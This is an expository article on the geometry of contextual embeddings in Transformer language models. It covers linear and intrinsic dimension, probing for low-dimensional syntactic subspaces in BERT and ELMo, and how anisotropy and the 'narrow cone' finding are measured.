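# Low-dimensional linear subspaces and isotropy in the contextual embeddings of Transformers

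## Contextual embeddings and three meanings of "low-dimensional"

A Transformer, the type of neural network used in almost all large language models, represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and recomputes those lists through a stack of layers. Each list is a vector, called an embedding, and can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Each vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025. Researchers who collect many of these vectors often describe the resulting cloud of points as low-dimensional, meaning roughly that the points leave most of the space empty. However, "low-dimensional" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the same cloud can be low-dimensional in one sense but not in another.

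### From tokens to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a table with one row of D numbers for each vocabulary item, and the matching row becomes the token's first vector. D is the ambient dimension, which is 768 in BERT-base. Researchers call this stage layer 0.

Every later layer changes the vector by adding to it, twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give equations that, with normalization left out, come to the following, where h is a token's vector as it enters the layer:

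h′ = h + Attention(h, vectors of other tokens)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Only the attention step makes one token's vector depend on other tokens. For the token at position i, the layer computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j within its reach. It multiplies vector i by one learned matrix to get a "query" and vector j by another to get a "key", takes the dot product of the two (multiply entry by entry, then sum), and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for position i is the sum over j of aᵢⱼ times vector j, after multiplication by further learned matrices. A layer runs several such "heads" in parallel and adds up their outputs. The feed-forward step works on each token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and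 multiplies by a second matrix to return to D numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. After the last layer, a model built to predict text converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Since the layers only add, the vector at any depth is the starting row plus the contributions of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that the layers read from the stream and add to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices to match, without changing what the model computes. On this argument, no single coordinate is special, and a property such as grammatical number may lie along a direction that mixes all 768. This is why the literature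 discusses directions and subspaces more than individual coordinates. The argument leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step with a separate learned factor for each coordinate, though the neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it.

A token's row in the embedding table is a static embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The vector that the model computes for the token at a later layer is a contextual embedding. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the difference with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" refers to the road rather than the chicken. The static vector for "it" stays the same, and the contextual vector can change only if attention from "it" covers the last word. BERT is an encoder, in which attention covers the words on both sides, so the last word can change the vector for "it". GPT-type models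 are decoders, in which attention covers only the current token and earlier ones. The two sentences are identical up to "it", so a decoder computes the same vector for "it" in both, and its vectors can differ only from the last word onward. A decoder can, however, use "pond" to interpret a later "bank" in the same sentence.

### Directions, variance and curved surfaces

The position of an embedding along a direction is its dot product with a vector of length one in that direction. A linear subspace is the set of points one can reach from the origin by moving along a few directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane. A projection maps each point to its position within a subspace and discards the rest. A matrix can represent this map, and its rank is the number of independent directions in the output. Sending (x, y, z) to (x, y) has rank 2. Sending (x,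 y, z) to (x + y, 2x + 2y) also outputs two numbers, but the second is always twice the first, so the rank is 1.

The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) have mean (0, 0). Their covariance matrix describes how the coordinates vary around that mean. Each coordinate has variance 2.5, and their covariance, the average product of their deviations, is 2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. For the four points, the first component is the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 4.5, and the second is (1, −1), with variance 0.5. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, and both are needed to reach 99%.

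Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used a closely related calculation to measure how much context changes a word's vector. He collected the vectors of the same word, such as "dog", from different sentences in BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a Transformer. If context had no effect, a single direction would account for all the vectors of "dog". After correcting for the share of variance that one direction explains among randomly chosen words, he found that a single direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors on average. A single fixed vector per word would therefore be a poor substitute for the contextual ones, at least in these early models.

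Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction alone. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the cloud above, (2, 1) and (−1, −2) have a cosine of −0.8. Adding 10 to every coordinate of every point shifts the cloud without changing its covariance or principal components, but the two points become (12, 11) and (9, 8), and their cosine rises to 0.9999. A large shared mean can therefore dominate cosine similarity. This matters when interpreting Ethayarajh's conclusion that embeddings occupy a narrow cone, which was based on the finding that random words in GPT-2's last layer have nearly perfect cosine similarity.

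A manifold is a set that may curve overall but looks like ordinary flat space close up. The Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space but is a two-dimensional manifold, because two numbers, latitude and longitude, locate any place on it (at the poles, longitude is arbitrary).

### Three questions about one cloud

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many directions are enough to predict one property. They used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a model's frozen embeddings. They trained one probe on the full vectors and others on vectors projected down to d directions, then found the smallest d at which accuracy was within a chosen tolerance, five percentage points, of the best achievable. These d directions form a feature subspace. For part of speech in ELMo and BERT,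 fewer than ten directions were enough in most layers.

That number depends on the property and does not measure variance. Suppose the property in the four-point cloud is whether x exceeds y. The minor direction, (1, −1), is enough to determine this, although it holds only a tenth of the variance. A researcher who kept only the first principal component would lose the property completely.

Measuring how many directions hold the variance of the whole cloud requires no labels or probe. The usual measure is the linear dimension, the number of principal components needed to hold a stated share of the variance, often 99%. The result depends on the share chosen. For example, the four points have a linear dimension of 1 at 90% and 2 at 99%. The participation ratio avoids this threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals D when all D eigenvalues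 are equal and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. For the four points it is 25 / 20.5, or about 1.2. A cloud is isotropic if its variance is equal in every direction, and anisotropic otherwise.

The question about local degrees of freedom allows for curvature. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) contrasts PCA-based estimates, which assume that the data lie near one flat subspace, with nonlinear methods, which let the data lie near a curved manifold. The nonlinear methods infer the manifold's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, from distances or other geometric relations among neighbouring points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) adopts one formal definition, based on the share of the cloud that lies within a distance r of a given point.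 If that share shrinks like r to the power d as r goes to zero, the dimension at that point is d. Halving r halves the share on a line (d = 1) and cuts it to a quarter on a filled disc (d = 2). Estimates for language models are far below the ambient dimension; *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, puts the peak at about 19 to 22 for six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

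### A circle in a tilted plane

The three answers differ for a circle. Consider the points (x, y, z) that satisfy x + y + z = 0 and lie at distance 1 from the origin. They form a circle in a plane tilted relative to all three axes. An angle θ determines each point's position, cos θ · u + sin θ · v, where u = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and v = (1, 1, −2)/√6.

If the points spread evenly around the circle, each of the three coordinates has the same variance, one third, so looking at the coordinates one at a time doesn't reveal that the points lie in a plane. PCA does reveal it, because the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The linear dimension is therefore two, and the participation ratio is also exactly two. The intrinsic dimension is one, because a point on the circle can only move forward or back. The single direction u is enough to tell the right half (cos θ above zero) from the left half, by checking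 whether x is larger than y.

The two answers of "one" are largely unrelated. Identifying which quarter of the circle a point lies in takes two linear directions, even though the circle has only one degree of freedom, because projecting onto a line folds the circle flat and puts points from different quarters on top of each other. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low linear one. A curve in 768 dimensions with the coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 384θ, sin 384θ still has one degree of freedom, yet its variance is equal in every direction, and PCA needs 761 components to reach 99%. The only general constraint is that a manifold that lies wholly inside a d-dimensional subspace cannot have more than d degrees of freedom.

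The tilted circle is also less artificial than it looks, because layer normalization can produce one. In its original form, layer normalization subtracts from each vector the mean of its coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Ferrando and colleagues describe the subtraction as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and the division as a move onto a sphere of radius √D. With three coordinates, the result is exactly such a circle, apart from its radius. With 768 coordinates, the operation removes two degrees of freedom and leaves 766, so it cannot explain intrinsic dimension estimates of ten or twenty.

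### The choice of points, layer and method

A Transformer produces a vector for every token of every text at every layer, and researchers choose which of these vectors to combine into a cloud. Hernandez and Andreas pooled the word vectors from a whole annotated corpus. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses only the last token of each text, in batches of 10,000 texts, so the cloud has one point per text and its shape reflects how texts differ. In a decoder, only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, measured the geometry within each of 539 documents, using about 1,200 word vectors per document, and averaged the results.

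These choices can change the trend across layers as well as the measured value. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts stays nearly constant across the layers of three models, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which cosine similarity rose through the layers of Llama. That study compared tokens of the same prompt, which attention updates jointly, so a rise is to be expected.

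*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that comparisons of intrinsic dimension can depend on how many different words are sampled. In Qwen3-8B, the estimated intrinsic dimension was higher for 10,000 noun occurrences than for 10,000 preposition occurrences at nearly every layer. However, the noun sample had more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When both classes were cut to 25 words, with 400 occurrences of each word, the order reversed, so the first result can't simply be credited to the richer meanings of nouns.

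Their explanation is that occurrences of the same word tend to cluster, so the estimate depends on whether a point's neighbourhood stays inside one word's cluster or extends to other words. The estimator used distances out to the 128th neighbour, and the original sample had on average about four occurrences per noun and over 200 per preposition. It therefore largely compared how nouns differ from one another with how a single preposition varies across contexts. With 400 occurrences per word, both estimates measure variation across contexts, and prepositions vary along more directions. This fits Ethayarajh's earlier observation that words like "of" and "to" have some of the most context-dependent vectors.

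In the three models that Domenichelli and colleagues examined, the average intrinsic dimension rises from early to middle layers and then falls or levels off, so a reported value is incomplete without the layer where it was measured.

Even with the points and the layer fixed, an intrinsic dimension is an idealization. Schulte and Rügamer observe that a vocabulary is finite, so texts of bounded length can produce only finitely many vectors, and a finite set of points has dimension zero under the formal definition. This is because the share of the cloud within distance r of a point stops shrinking once r is smaller than the gap to its nearest neighbour. An estimate of ten can therefore only mean that, at the distances separating the sampled vectors, they spread out roughly like points on a ten-dimensional surface.

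## Small linear subspaces that carry linguistic features

A few directions can be enough to predict a grammatical property, even if the embeddings as a whole vary along hundreds. Hernandez and Andreas searched for the smallest such set of directions in ELMo and BERT-base. They used text from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word has a part-of-speech tag and every sentence has a dependency tree. The tree links every word except one to another word, its head. In "the old dog barked", for example, "old" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject.

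The probe was tested on three tasks. For part of speech, it assigned a word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun. For relation labels, it received two linked words and assigned the link one of 45 labels, such as subject. For dependency edges, it received a word and predicted its head in the sentence.

### Training the projection and the probe together

For a given number d, the method multiplies each embedding h by a matrix Π with d rows and D columns, and passes the resulting d numbers to a small neural network:

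softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · Πh))

ReLU sets negative entries to zero, which makes the network nonlinear. Training adjusts Π, W₁ and W₂ together to find the d directions that help this network most. Hernandez and Andreas repeated the training for every d from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and so on up to D. For each layer they report the smallest d that stays within their tolerance of five percentage points on held-out text.

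That tolerance affects how many dimensions count as enough. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe for part of speech reached 97% accuracy with the full vector and 94% with five dimensions, which is within the tolerance. On the same layer, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports 97.0% for a linear probe restricted to ten dimensions. Five dimensions therefore give most of the accuracy, and about ten give practically all of it.

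A small d isn't remarkable on its own. Even a single line could hold 45 tags if the words of each tag occupied their own stretch of it. Almost any projection onto a line also keeps a finite set of distinct vectors distinct, so in a strict sense no information is lost even at d = 1. The sweep measures how many directions a small network needs to learn the property, and that number can only be interpreted alongside a comparison.

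### Arbitrary labels as a comparison

Hewitt and Liang had designed such a comparison, called the control task. For part of speech, it gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. The labels are drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

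On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random tags. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Narrowing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%.

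Hernandez and Andreas also ran their sweep on the controls. For the relation-label control, they assigned a random label to each pair of words. Each table entry gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the number of dimensions. Layer 0 is the static embedding.

| Task | ELMo 0 | ELMo 1 | ELMo 2 | BERT 0 | BERT 1 | BERT 4 | BERT 8 | BERT 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92 / 6 | 93 / 5 | 93 / 6 | 81 / 4 | 84 / 5 | 88 / 6 | 88 / 7 | 85 / 10 |
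| Part-of-speech control | 95 / 256 | 88 / 256 | 82 / 256 | 77 / 26 | 80 / 128 | 80 / 128 | 75 / 256 | 68 / 256 |
| Relation label | 86 / 5 | 93 / 3 | 92 / 4 | 83 / 6 | 88 / 6 | 90 / 5 | 90 / 5 | 88 / 6 |
| Relation control | 55 / 512 | 40 / 512 | 33 / 256 | 47 / 256 | 43 / 256 | 38 / 256 | 25 / 64 | 20 / 24 |
| Edge | 37 / 11 | 84 / 13 | 79 / 21 | 60 / 13 | 71 / 17 | 77 / 13 | 81 / 13 | 76 / 20 |
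| Edge control | 76 / 13 | 82 / 17 | 78 / 23 | 80 / 7 | 80 / 9 | 79 / 10 | 71 / 12 | 65 / 11 |

At BERT's layer 4, six dimensions are enough for 88% accuracy on part of speech, while arbitrary word labels need 128 dimensions to reach 80%. The sweep goes straight from 64 dimensions to 128, so the second figure shows only that 64 were too few. The contrast is as strong for relation labels, although a low dimension there can also be a sign of failure. At layer 12, the relation control needs only 24 dimensions, but its accuracy is just 20%, so discarding directions could do little further harm.

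Context improves accuracy without making the encoding more compact. BERT's static embeddings give 81% accuracy on part of speech with four dimensions, and its layer 8 gives 88% with seven.

Part of the gap between real and arbitrary labels may come from the probe, whose hidden layer is as wide as its input. If that input is the projected vector, as the description suggests, a probe on six dimensions has six hidden units and could hardly memorize thousands of arbitrary labels, wherever the information lies. The real tags are still much easier to read from a few directions, because words with the same tag lie near each other along them. But the control's figure of 128 isn't a reliable count of the directions that identify a word.

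### Where the pattern breaks

The dependency edge task needs 13 to 20 dimensions across BERT's contextual layers, more than the other two tasks, while its control needs only 9 to 12. In ELMo's contextual layers, the control needs slightly more dimensions than the real task (17 versus 13, and 23 versus 21).

This control is unusually easy. A random head must be defined for sentences of any length, so Hewitt and Liang allowed only three behaviours. A word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Hernandez and Andreas conjecture that with so few options the network can find a nonlinear boundary that memorizes each word's behaviour, citing as evidence the lower accuracy of linear probes on this control. In BERT's contextual layers, however, switching to a linear probe of the same rank lowered accuracy by one to four points on the control and by three to eight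 on the real edges. The small number of options is still a convincing explanation, but the linear probes add little support for it. Either way, the edge results don't show that syntactic links are more compact than arbitrary ones.

Probes on an untrained BERT with random weights had considerably lower accuracy on all the tasks, and part of speech at layer 1 needed 14 dimensions instead of 5. Accuracy on real edges was only 36% to 52%, compared with 60% to 81% in the trained model. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the compact encoding.

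### A linear subspace with a nonlinear reader

The paper's title refers to linear geometry, but only the projection in Hernandez and Andreas's probe is linear. The probe could learn, for example, a property that depends on whether a point in a plane lies inside or outside a circle. Two linear directions are enough to determine this property, but no straight line separates the two classes. The main results therefore leave open whether the classes are linearly separable within the subspace.

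An appendix reports results with a linear classifier in place of the network and the same number of dimensions. At BERT's layer 4, part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 88%, and relation-label accuracy fell from 90% to 89%. On ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy was a point or so higher. Accuracy fell more for real edges, for example from 81% to 75% at BERT's layer 8, and most for memorizing arbitrary word labels, from 80% to 69% at layer 4. A footnote describes the encodings as low-dimensional but nonlinear, while the appendix concludes that most of the relevant variables are linear. The results support the appendix's conclusion for part of speech and relation labels, but fit the footnote's description better for edges.

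*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) later found a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes in models that embed whole sentences. Linear probes for part of speech scored up to 0.89, and nonlinear probes up to 0.94.

### Nested subspaces and single neurons

Hernandez and Andreas then looked for structure inside the part-of-speech subspace. They kept the tags for nouns, replaced all other tags with "not applicable", and looked for the smallest subspace of at most ten dimensions that gave 95% accuracy. Next they projected the embeddings onto it and searched within it for a smaller subspace that could distinguish the proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and present-tense verb forms.

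In many layers, the search found noun and verb subspaces with about half as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace that contained them. In BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4, it found no low-dimensional subspace for nouns inside the one for part of speech. The procedure guarantees the nesting, because each search is restricted to the previous result, so the finding is that fewer dimensions are enough at each step. This is partly to be expected when a task has fewer labels, and a comparison with arbitrary groups of tags would be needed to show how much of the reduction is due to grammar.

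The directions don't line up with individual coordinates, or neurons. Starting from a ten-dimensional probe, Hernandez and Andreas repeatedly zeroed the coordinate whose removal reduced accuracy least, without retraining the probe. For part of speech, they could remove about a third of BERT's 768 coordinates without a significant loss. For relation labels, accuracy began to fall almost immediately in some layers. A subspace of six or seven dimensions therefore draws on several hundred neurons, as expected if no coordinate is special. This number is an upper bound, because a greedy search can miss a smaller set that works equally well.

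### Removing the directions

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, Hernandez and Andreas deleted the subspaces and observed BERT's predictions. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, the matrix

N = I − UUᵀ

removes a vector's position within the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. In the four-point cloud used earlier, removing the direction (1, −1) sends both (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5). No probe can then tell which point had x greater than y, but positions along (1, 1) are intact.

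The test sentences had the form "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which the verb must agree with "author" despite the nearer plural "senators". Hernandez and Andreas masked either the subject or the verb, removed four dimensions for nouns or three for verbs from the masked word's vector in the last layer, and then had BERT predict the word.

Removing the noun dimensions weakened BERT's preference for the correct form of the subject but had little effect on its choice between verb forms. Removing the verb dimensions weakened its preference for the correct verb form but had little effect on the subject. Each deletion serves as a control for the other, because both discard less than 1% of the dimensions. BERT also continued to predict the right part of speech. The total probability of nouns in the subject slot fell from 0.85 to 0.82 after the noun deletion, and the total probability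 of verbs in the verb slot fell from 0.54 to 0.50 after the verb deletion.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel et al., 2020) removes much more. It trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats this until the classifier can do no better than guess the most common label. When Hernandez and Andreas used INLP for the verb deletion, the probability of verbs in the verb slot fell from 0.54 to 0.38. For the noun deletion, the probability of nouns in the subject slot fell from 0.85 to 0.74. INLP also harmed agreement more.

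The comparison indicates that BERT also stores grammatical information outside the smallest subspace from which a probe can read it. The three-dimensional verb subspace came from a task that included the label "not a verb", so it must separate verbs from other words to some extent. But BERT still put verbs in the verb slot after this subspace was removed, so other directions must also carry that distinction.

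The experiment has two other limits. The deletion happens after the last layer, where only BERT's output stage remains, so it shows that this stage gets the singular or plural form from those directions, but not how earlier layers compute agreement. A successful deletion also doesn't establish how many directions the model uses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies signals of whether a model's answer is correct, argues that erasure shows that a subspace is necessary but doesn't bound the rank of the subspace the model uses. The paper gets its bound by training a subspace on the effects of interventions, and this method worked best with one to five dimensions in five models.

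### Whether anisotropy explains the small numbers

Hernandez and Andreas note in a footnote that their controls need many dimensions, so low dimensionality is a property of the linguistic features and not of the embeddings. They make this point because contextual embeddings are known to be anisotropic, which could mean that the vectors occupy only a few dimensions and that any task would need only a few.

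The word-label control was still improving beyond 64 dimensions at BERT's layers 1 and 4. This rules out the strongest version of the objection, that the vectors lie in only ten directions, because an eleventh could not then improve any probe. Usable information fills far more than ten directions, even allowing for the limited memory of narrow probes.

A mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the controls also shows that anisotropy alone cannot determine the smallest sufficient d. If we replace every embedding h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, a probe that used Πh can apply ΠA⁻¹ to the new vectors and receive the same d numbers, so the smallest sufficient d doesn't change. We can choose A to give the new embeddings equal variance in every direction, as long as the old ones had some variance in each. Isotropic and highly anisotropic embeddings can therefore have the same d.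 In practice, d and anisotropy are not fully independent, because training tends to pick up high-variance directions faster.

Neither argument shows whether the feature directions have high or low variance. The controls would look the same if part of speech occupied the six directions with the most variance, with word identity spread over the remaining hundreds, or if it occupied six directions with hardly any variance. Comparing the learned d-dimensional projection with the top d principal components would help distinguish these cases, but Hernandez and Andreas did not make that comparison.

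Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, took embeddings of the words in stories and a film from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, and used them to predict brain recordings of people listening to the stories or watching the film. A projection trained to make this prediction needed tens of dimensions (20 on average in one dataset) to come within 1% of its best performance, while principal components needed hundreds. Many of the useful directions were therefore not among those with the most variance.

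For static embeddings, *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) tested one principal component at a time and found that the amount of syntactic information in a component did not depend on how much variance the component explained. Both results make it unlikely that feature subspaces coincide with high-variance directions, although neither concerns part of speech in BERT.

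### Whole trees

The search for low-rank syntax began with a more ambitious target. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether one linear map could recover the entire dependency tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" stands next to "was", but it is the chef who was out of food, so "chef" is closer to "was" in the tree. The structural probe learns a matrix B, with k rows, such that for every pair of words

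‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

Connecting the words so that the total distance is as small as possible then gives a predicted tree. The method uses only a linear map and a fixed formula, with no nonlinear probe.

Squared distances can match a branching tree exactly, which unsquared distances cannot. If each link in the tree gets its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them.

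The probe recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large and 77.0% from ELMo, ignoring link direction and type. Passing static ELMo vectors through an untrained layer gave 59.8%, and linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. Accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128 in all three models tested. This may be partly because an exact embedding of a tree with n words needs n − 1 dimensions, so sentence length matters as well as the model. That could help explain why different models levelled off at a similar point. These dimensions aren't comparable with the 13 to 20 for edges, where a nonlinear probe only had to identify each word's head and was allowed to lose five points of accuracy.

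*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that a simple parser with the same number and arrangement of parameters as the structural probe recovered more links from the same vectors in most of the languages tested.

More recent tests show that probes recover some syntactic links less accurately than others. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes tended to link words that stood close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4. The probes did far better overall than distances between the raw embeddings, but no better on deeply nested links. Word predictability had little effect.

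In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each type of syntactic link separately, using 64-dimensional probes on five models from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. Links within fixed expressions were among the easiest to recover, and links between clauses were among the hardest. In BERT-base, three quantities explained 74% of the variation in scores among 42 link types: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the head words. A probe that had found a fully abstract code for syntax should depend less on which words fill the roles.

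It is also unclear how much models depend on this code. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the accuracy of syntax probes on many models with those models' scores on targeted grammar tests. Overall, higher probe accuracy did not predict better grammar. The only significant correlations were for two of the three probes, on tests of whether words such as "herself" agree with what they refer to.

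### Inflection and agreement in current models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended word-level probing to 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, and to six languages. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, a linear probe identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on random labels, was 0.4 to 0.6 across languages, so memorization explains only part of the result. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80% to 100% and declined with depth, most steeply in Turkish, where it fell from 95% to 25%.

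Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero throughout. This is hard to avoid because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is largely memorization. Li and Subramani also caution that task difficulty could account for some of the contrast, since there are far more lexemes than inflections. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) found that additional post-training of Llama-3-8B generally raised the accuracy of linear part-of-speech probes in later layers.

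The middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia are anisotropic, with a handful of principal components accounting for over 90% of the variance. Inflection is still easy to decode from these layers, as the argument about invertible matrices predicts.

Li and Subramani did not vary the rank of their probes, so they have no figure to compare with BERT's six dimensions. Their evidence for compactness is that adding a single vector, the difference between the average embeddings of two inflections, usually changed the inflection their probe detected. This worked less well in the layers where a few components dominated the variance. However, they measured success with the probe itself, not with the text the model produced.

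In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B, for directions along which the embeddings vary across prompts and which also change the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". One direction stood out in late layers of every model. His score is the probability that a plural prompt gets a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 means no agreement. Keeping only this direction gave a score of at least 0.91. Removing it gave at most 0.25, so what remained favoured the wrong verb, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The leading principal components were not both necessary and sufficient for number agreement.

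A single direction is partly expected here, because the target is one number, and one direction would fully determine it if the remaining layers were exactly linear. They aren't, as Schiffman notes, so the result was not guaranteed. The result also doesn't mean that all grammar is one-dimensional, and singular is not necessarily the mirror image of plural. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) broke down the vectors of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, into interpretable features. The plural features could make the model produce plural verbs, but the singular features were less effective. The paper concludes that the model marks plural and treats singular as the absence of that mark. One direction could represent this too, with singular near zero and plural further out.

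A task with several steps requires more dimensions. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect that "John" is repeated and predict "Mary". Schiffman found that 6 to 51 dimensions, spread over two positions in the sentence, were enough for the task in the six models, but he had to remove 16 to 143 to disrupt it. As with BERT's verbs, the models keep more copies of the information than they need.

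The closest recent counterpart to the 2021 rank counts is *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which measures subspaces for arithmetic concepts, such as the last digit of an answer, in three language models. These subspaces have a median of nine dimensions, but the mean is 18.3 and the largest has 199. Most pairs overlap more than expected by chance, partly because related concepts depend on the same digits. Adding up the sizes of feature subspaces therefore doesn't give the number of dimensions the embeddings occupy as a whole.

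## How isotropy is measured and why embeddings look like a narrow cone

The claim that contextual embeddings occupy a narrow cone is based on the high average cosine similarity between random words. A large mean vector shared by the embeddings can account for most of this similarity, even if the embeddings spread equally in every direction around that mean.

### Random words with similar vectors

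Ethayarajh passed sentences from sentence-similarity tests through ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2, and sampled 1,000 word vectors from each layer. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between random pairs would be 0. He found this only in ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in layer 12. It generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although it was much higher in BERT's layer 11 than in its layer 12.

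He then used these averages as a baseline for measuring the effect of context. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences. He subtracted the baseline from it because a high self-similarity does not show that context changes little if random words are just as similar. For example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has occurrences that are less alike than random words are. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, which he took to mean that these vectors are almost maximally context-specific. However, when the baseline is this high, the subtraction nearly guarantees a value near zero. With a baseline of 0.99, the adjusted value cannot exceed 0.01, even if context has no effect.

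His finding that a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance also needs a qualification. He defined the explained share as σ₁² / Σσᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of a word's vectors. Even before he corrected for random words, the reported share was below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, and about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. The formula as written cannot give such low values for BERT, because for vectors of similar length it gives at least their average cosine, which is far above 0.05 for occurrences of the same word in BERT.

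He must therefore have measured the variance around each word's average vector. If so, the 5% shows that occurrences of a word vary in many directions around their average, but not that the average would be a poor substitute for them. His own benchmarks suggest that one vector per word can work quite well. The static vectors he made by condensing each word's vectors from BERT's layer 1 into one outperformed GloVe, a standard set of static embeddings, on seven of nine tests.

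### An isotropic cloud inside a cone

Take random noise in 768 dimensions with a variance of one in every direction, and add 3 to every coordinate of every point. The added vector μ has a squared length of 9 × 768 = 6,912. The noise in each point has a squared length of about 768, and it is nearly perpendicular both to μ and to the noise in any other point. For two random points, this gives

cosine ≈ 6,912 / (6,912 + 768) = 0.9

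Every point lies at an angle of about 18 degrees to μ, so the cloud sits in a narrow cone. The variance is still equal in all 768 directions, so a narrow cone does not imply a low-dimensional subspace. Subtracting μ brings the average cosine down to about 0 and leaves the covariance unchanged.

The average cosine depends only on this kind of offset. If we rescale all vectors to length one, their average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports both the average cosine and a closely related ratio, the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. In the example this ratio is 0.95, and its square is 0.9.

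Average cosine can also make anisotropic embeddings look isotropic. Points scattered evenly on both sides of the origin along a line have an average cosine of 0, even though they span only one dimension.

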